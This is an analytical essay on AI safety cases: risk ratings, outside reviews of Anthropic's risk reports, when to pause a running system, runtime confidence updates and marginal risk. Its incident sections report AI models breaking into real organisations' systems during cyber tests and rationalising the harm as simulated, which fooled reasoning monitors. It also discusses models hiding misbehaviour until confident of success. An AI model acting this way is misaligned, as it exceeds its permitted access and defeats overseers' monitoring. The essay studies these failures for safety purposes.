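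The next review was more critical. In February, Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that the document did not adequately support this rating. The section was about five pages long, compared with about 45 on sabotage, and its main point was that the model was far from able to do all the work such research requires. METR wrote one review of the text it first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes, and recommended that readers use the first.

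METR's finding means that a reader relying only on that section should have been less confident than the rating implied. It does not mean that the risk was high, because a conclusion may be true even when the published reasons for it are inadequate, as with the safety argument for the particle collider.

METR reached almost the reverse result when it examined the same topic in the August document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. Anthropic believed the speedup was smaller. METR therefore accepted the top claim while doubting one of the claims beneath it. This is consistent because Anthropic treats the threshold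 as a warning that comes before the danger, so losing that claim removes some of the margin of safety without making the conclusion false.

How much a review can reveal depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. For the November review, METR had a private version of the document and extensive internal data. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A right of veto still weakens the evidence somewhat, because readers cannot tell whether the company blocked other reviews.

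Anthropic also included a review by Claude, its own family of models. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that a company that knows what its alignment assessment will measure may end up training its models to do well on it. This criticism is worth considering whoever makes it. Praise from Claude would count for less, because a model with strong covert capabilities could not be trusted to report flaws in an argument that it lacked them.

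### Why the ratings are in words

The pilot partly explains why Anthropic avoided numbers. The company chose the title "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have reached any particular level of risk decided in advance. A number would also have suggested agreement among its staff that did not exist. In August, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities for automated research were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

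In return, readers get a lot of information they would not otherwise have. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes tests of the model's abilities. Anthropic says its risk reports also cover safeguards and models that only its own staff use. The August document revealed that Model 2 existed, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding and generating data. Mowshowitz, who rejects several of the company's arguments, was at first sceptical about the value of these reports but now welcomes them because they disclose mistakes the company could have kept to itself. If Anthropic had withheld a rating until everyone agreed on a number, it might have published nothing.

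Verbal risk ratings can be compared over time. The pilot rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic described the risk from the model Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised the misalignment rating to "low". But Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", so it is unclear how far apart these ratings are.

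That makes them hard to use in a decision. The invented system has a 0.079% chance of causing an accident, which many people would call very low, yet the developer should pause if it decides by expected deaths. In February, Anthropic concluded that because its risks were low, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test has to compare amounts, and the amounts could be large. The same document gave priority to forms of sabotage that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If, purely for illustration, this likelihood is 1% and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, sabotage that raised the likelihood to 1.5% would cause 40 million expected deaths. The risk then amounts to 40 expected deaths if "very low" means that such sabotage has a one in a million chance of happening, and 40,000 if it means one in 1,000.

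## Should an AI system keep running when one of its safety claims weakens?

Suppose the hypothetical developer improved its list of hazards, became 99% confident in it and started the system. Its doubt about the whole argument was then about 3.9%, below the break-even level of 4.9%. Halfway through the year, someone finds a fault that lets people past the misuse filters. The developer now knows that one of its four claims is false, so the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 per year. If the risk is the same every day, each further day of running causes about 27 expected deaths, compared with one or two for each day of pausing, so the developer should pause the system by the next morning.

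Most real cases are harder, because new evidence usually weakens a claim without refuting it. If a user reports something that might be a hole in the filters, the developer's doubt about them might rise from 1% to 10%. Running the system would then mean about 3.5 expected deaths a day and pausing it about 1.4, so the developer should still pause. Even a rise to 2% would bring the decision to the break-even point.

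### How continuing differs from a first release

A developer that cannot decide whether to release a system leaves it off, but a system already in use keeps running while the developer is undecided. The burden of proof therefore shifts to whoever wants to stop the system, although nobody decided that it should.

Some of the harm may also have happened already. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional robotics company whose AI agent writes the code for robots that work alongside people. The company's safety argument includes a claim about taking the agent out of use, which faces three challenges about timing: staff may respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent may become more capable while the claim is still supposed to hold, and its code may already be in products that customers have bought. Hidden backdoors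 in code and poisoned training data, two of Anthropic's eight pathways to catastrophe, would also remain after a shutdown. In such cases the developer has to stop the system and also check its past work.

Stopping can also do more harm than never starting, because users come to depend on the system. A hospital that has reassigned the staff who used to do the work cannot bring them back immediately.

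On the other hand, operation produces evidence that no test before release could. METR (2026) wrote in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6 that several weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident in Anthropic's conclusion. But the strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly people look for incidents. In January, an early version of the same model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. This happened in a test rather than in public use, so it does not refute METR's point, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months.

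A clean record is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes, as the earlier calculation for a year without an accident showed. Mowshowitz argues that people who would lose everything if caught often do nothing until they are confident of success, and that as models improve, one that understood the risks of misbehaving might do the same. Its developer could learn very little from its good behaviour before then.

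### Between carrying on and withdrawal

A developer with a weakened claim has several choices besides running the system as before and shutting it down for good.

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Carry on and watch | The total doubt is still below the break-even level, and monitoring would reveal trouble in time |
| Restrict some uses | The weak claim matters mainly for those uses |
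| Add a safeguard | The new safeguard would not fail for the same reason as the old one |
| Pause while testing the claim | A test could settle the matter fairly soon |
| Withdraw the system | No repair or test is in prospect |

For example, the hypothetical developer might restrict the system to hospitals and still save 400 of the 500 patients. This is better than a full pause if it brings the yearly chance of an accident below 1 in 2,500. With a known hole in the filters, the restriction would have to make an accident at least 25 times less likely, which may be possible if everyone who exploits the hole is outside the hospitals.

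A developer can also start with restrictions and loosen them later. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first limited use of its unreleased Model 2 to parts of the company with better controls, then let employees use it more widely. The company reviewed the model before this internal use, but the review was much shorter than a full risk report and consisted mainly of discussions among key people.

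Whether to keep running during a test depends partly on how much harm stopping would do. Suppose that switching the system off and on again would cause 30 additional deaths because hospitals need time to adjust. Given the 10% doubt about the filters, each day of pausing saves about 2.1 lives. If the test finds a hole, which has a 10% chance, the developer will have to stop anyway, so waiting for the result avoids 27 of those 30 deaths on average. Pausing immediately is therefore better only if the test will take more than about 13 days. Organisations are usually tempted to do the opposite, because they are more willing to stop for an afternoon than for a month.

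### Why Anthropic raised its rating

The rating changed after the Hugging Face hack led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed the three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 went beyond that test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in the public versions.

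On 14 August, Anthropic published its risk report and raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited the incidents as its reason. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities.

Mowshowitz notes that the argument does not deal directly with cybersecurity, so it is unclear which of the eight claims the incidents weakened. The best candidate is the claim that known misalignment would do little harm. Anthropic's April risk update reported that a model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, but the company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. The incidents came from the same tendency, and Anthropic later wrote that they had changed its view of how severe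 the consequences could be.

### What the company learned afterwards

The rating came before Anthropic had finished studying the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. The models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, and a faulty setup had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading. The company now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted drawing strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from its writing.

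Part of the evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when it had unambiguous evidence that they were real. Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about being real.

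Other findings were more reassuring. Each incident involved a single model working on the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. After its first search missed a fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

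Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The bias that led the model to do harm would also have hidden that harm from one of the safeguards, so two of the August claims, that known misalignment does little harm and that safeguards are likely to catch it, can fail together.

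### What changed and what did not

Anthropic responded mainly by adding safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) announced changes to security and alignment on 31 August. The company monitored its models more thoroughly, strengthened the environments in which it trains and tests them, and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It also added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents. For customers, it introduced a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

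According to Axios, the higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown in development. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use, so the new rating was not the reason for withholding it.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

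Continuing with more safeguards is a reasonable response to these failures, because they happened in tests with the usual protections switched off, and isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented them. It is a weaker response to the doubt about detection, which also affects everyday use inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, researchers read about 50 flagged records of that use a week, after an automatic filter has reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of the company's evaluations, the filter also discarded most of the real cases.

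### Can one word register a small doubt?

A rating in words can hide a large change in risk. In the invented figures from the comparison of Anthropic's factors, the risk is 0.1% if the models lack strong covert capabilities and 18% if they have them. If the probability that they have them rises from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises from about 0.28% to 1%. Someone who uses "very low" for anything up to 1% would report no change, although the risk has more than tripled.

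The August rating shows the opposite problem. It moved a full step even though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the previous rating. "Low" could mean that the company's best estimate of the risk had gone up, or that the estimate was the same and the company trusted it less. A higher estimate is a reason to restrict the system, while a less trustworthy one is a reason to investigate first, if that can be done quickly.

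A developer could give separate ratings for the risk and for confidence in the assessment, as in the climate reports that Hill uses as a model. It could also list the premises that several claims share and say which have weakened since the last report. Unlike a rating of "low", a statement such as "we are less sure that we would detect sabotage" would let a board act without agreeing on a number.

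### Updating confidence during operation

Engineers have begun to automate this kind of revision. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach measurements from a running system to individual claims in its safety case. As in the earlier work on subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r good observations and s bad ones,

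belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Their example is software that helps a car recognise construction zones by detecting traffic cones. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives 95.6% belief in the claim that it performs well enough, 4.3% disbelief and almost no uncertainty. (They then add some uncertainty in case the test data were poor.) While the car is driving, a monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the software misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Each batch changes the opinion in two steps:

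1. The method adds the batch to the existing evidence, which reduces uncertainty.
2. It then moves part of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief that the violations in the batch support.

The second step makes the method deliberately harsher than ordinary statistics. Suppose that two frames in a batch of ten are violations. If we added them to the original count, belief would fall only from 95.6% to 95.5%. The batch supports a disbelief of 2/12, or about 17%, so if the method removes that share from belief, belief falls to about 80%. Clean batches have a much smaller effect. If the opinion still rested on the full original count, it would take about 750 of them to bring belief back to 95%.

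Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. When the software missed several partly hidden cones, belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive provided too little evidence to remove all the uncertainty. The trial shows that the method behaves as intended, but not that a drop in belief predicts accidents. Also, the monitor always has the cones' true positions in a simulator.

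The penalty makes the result better suited to triggering a review than to calculating expected deaths. If the invented developer treated a belief of 80% as the probability that its filters work, it would greatly overstate the risk whenever a long good record had been interrupted by a few violations. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop persists, to avoid switching back and forth. That is sensible for retraining a cone detector but too slow for a fault expected to cause 27 deaths a day. They also suggest letting uncertainty grow without new evidence, which would stop a developer from relying indefinitely on old tests.

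For a misaligned AI system, the main difficulty is the monitor. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning would have recorded the session as harmless, and the update rule would then have raised confidence in the wrong claim. Measurements during operation can support claims about filters and access controls, because failures there leave traces. They offer little support for a claim that the list of hazards is complete, because people aren't measuring hazards they haven't thought of.

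### Do the people deciding understand the argument?

After an incident, someone has to decide quickly how a weakened claim affects the rest of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes checking in advance whether decision-makers can do this. They would each write a statement claiming that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they are asking this question rather than another. They would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Suggested exercises include defending the case without help from an AI system and finding the flaw in a plausible software-generated argument.

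The most useful part is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the point and whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision depends on something they don't understand, they must learn it, give good reasons for trusting somebody who does understand it, or refuse to decide.

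That last option works for a release but not for a system already in use, because refusing to decide leaves the system running. The register should therefore also record what happens to the system while a gap remains open. The proposal's developers applied it to two scenarios and showed that they could devise suitable tests, but nobody has taken those tests yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass them make better decisions.

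### Rules for proceeding

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both release and continued use. Companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk (a model may become more capable after the assessment), the assessment (tests may not have brought out everything the model can do) and the safeguards (people may find ways around them). A company may release a model or keep it in use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must first take measures to make them acceptable. These include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

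The code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose the invented developer breaks even at a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident, and adds a margin by halving its limit to 1 in 4,000. With a doubt of 3.9%, its risk is about 1 in 2,500, so it would have to pause, even though pausing leads to about 96 more expected deaths than running. A margin is most useful when the estimate assumes that every safety claim is true. If the developer has already included the chance that its argument fails, adding a margin counts part of that doubt twice.

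Anthropic's safety policy, which the company calls voluntary and revised in April, May and July 2026, also links precautions to thresholds. Anthropic planned to complete several security and monitoring measures by the time its models reached the early-warning threshold for automated research. If the July models had already crossed it, as METR thought plausible, and the measures were not close to complete, as Mowshowitz thought, the safeguards were late even though the catastrophic risk was low. A company could avoid this by leaving a safety margin and acting once it can no longer rule out that its models have crossed a threshold.

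Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much stricter standard for loosening them while a decision is pending, even if that has some drawbacks.

### Risk that others would create anyway

A developer can judge its system by absolute risk, meaning all the harm the system might cause, or by marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what would happen without it. Anthropic considers both in its August report, and Mowshowitz approves.

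The argument for judging by marginal risk is that a choice should depend on the difference it makes. Suppose that if the invented developer stopped, a rival would immediately serve the same patients with a system twice as dangerous. With the original doubt of 7.8%, stopping would raise the expected deaths from 791 to about 1,580. A strict limit on absolute risk would still require the developer to stop, even though stopping would increase the overall risk.

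The objection is that every developer can use this argument at once. Suppose the rival's system is equally dangerous. Each company can truthfully say that its own system adds nothing to the risk, because the other would step in. Both are therefore willing to run their systems, and 791 people can be expected to die. Each decision passes the marginal test on its own, but if the companies stopped together, the expected number of deaths would be 500.

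"Someone else would do it anyway" is also a claim that may be wrong, and the developer profits from believing it. Rivals do not always go ahead. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. If one company stops, that may also make it easier for others to stop. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore support its prediction about rivals with evidence, as it would any other safety claim. Regulators have less reason to use the marginal test, since they can restrict all the companies at once. The European code covers the risks stemming from the model itself.

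### Continuing with less than high assurance

Some people hope that companies will eventually run very powerful AI systems only with a high-assurance safety case, which is a thorough and checkable argument that the risk is very low. Very low could mean, for example, a less than 0.25% chance that a company's work ever leads to an existential catastrophe. There is a strong argument that companies are unlikely to meet this standard if systems that outperform the best human experts arrive within a few years.

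The case would have to show that the most capable states could not steal the system. That would require far better security than companies have, which could slow their work severely. The case would also have to show that the system was not scheming. Even if all the evidence were favourable, a reasonable person might still put the chance of scheming at 3%, and safeguards would then have to remove eleven-twelfths of the remaining risk. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but the developer would first need grounds to trust their work. The developer would also have to prove that the system was safe, and it might have an 80% chance of building a safe system but almost no chance of being able to prove it.

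A company that insisted on such a case might have to pause for years, and competitors would overtake it. On this view, a relatively careful company does more good by continuing with a weaker case, because it can study powerful systems, use them to improve safety and warn others about what it finds. It should then spend less effort arguing that it has met a fixed limit, and more on finding the precautions that reduce risk most and producing evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

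The weakness of this view is that every company can consider itself the careful one, and "less than high assurance" sets no lower limit. The argument also depends on competition, so it is much weaker if governments or the companies themselves can get everyone to slow down. Where they cannot, a developer that continues should at least say beforehand which findings would make it restrict or stop a system. A test for scheming does little for the people at risk if the company would keep the system running whatever the result.
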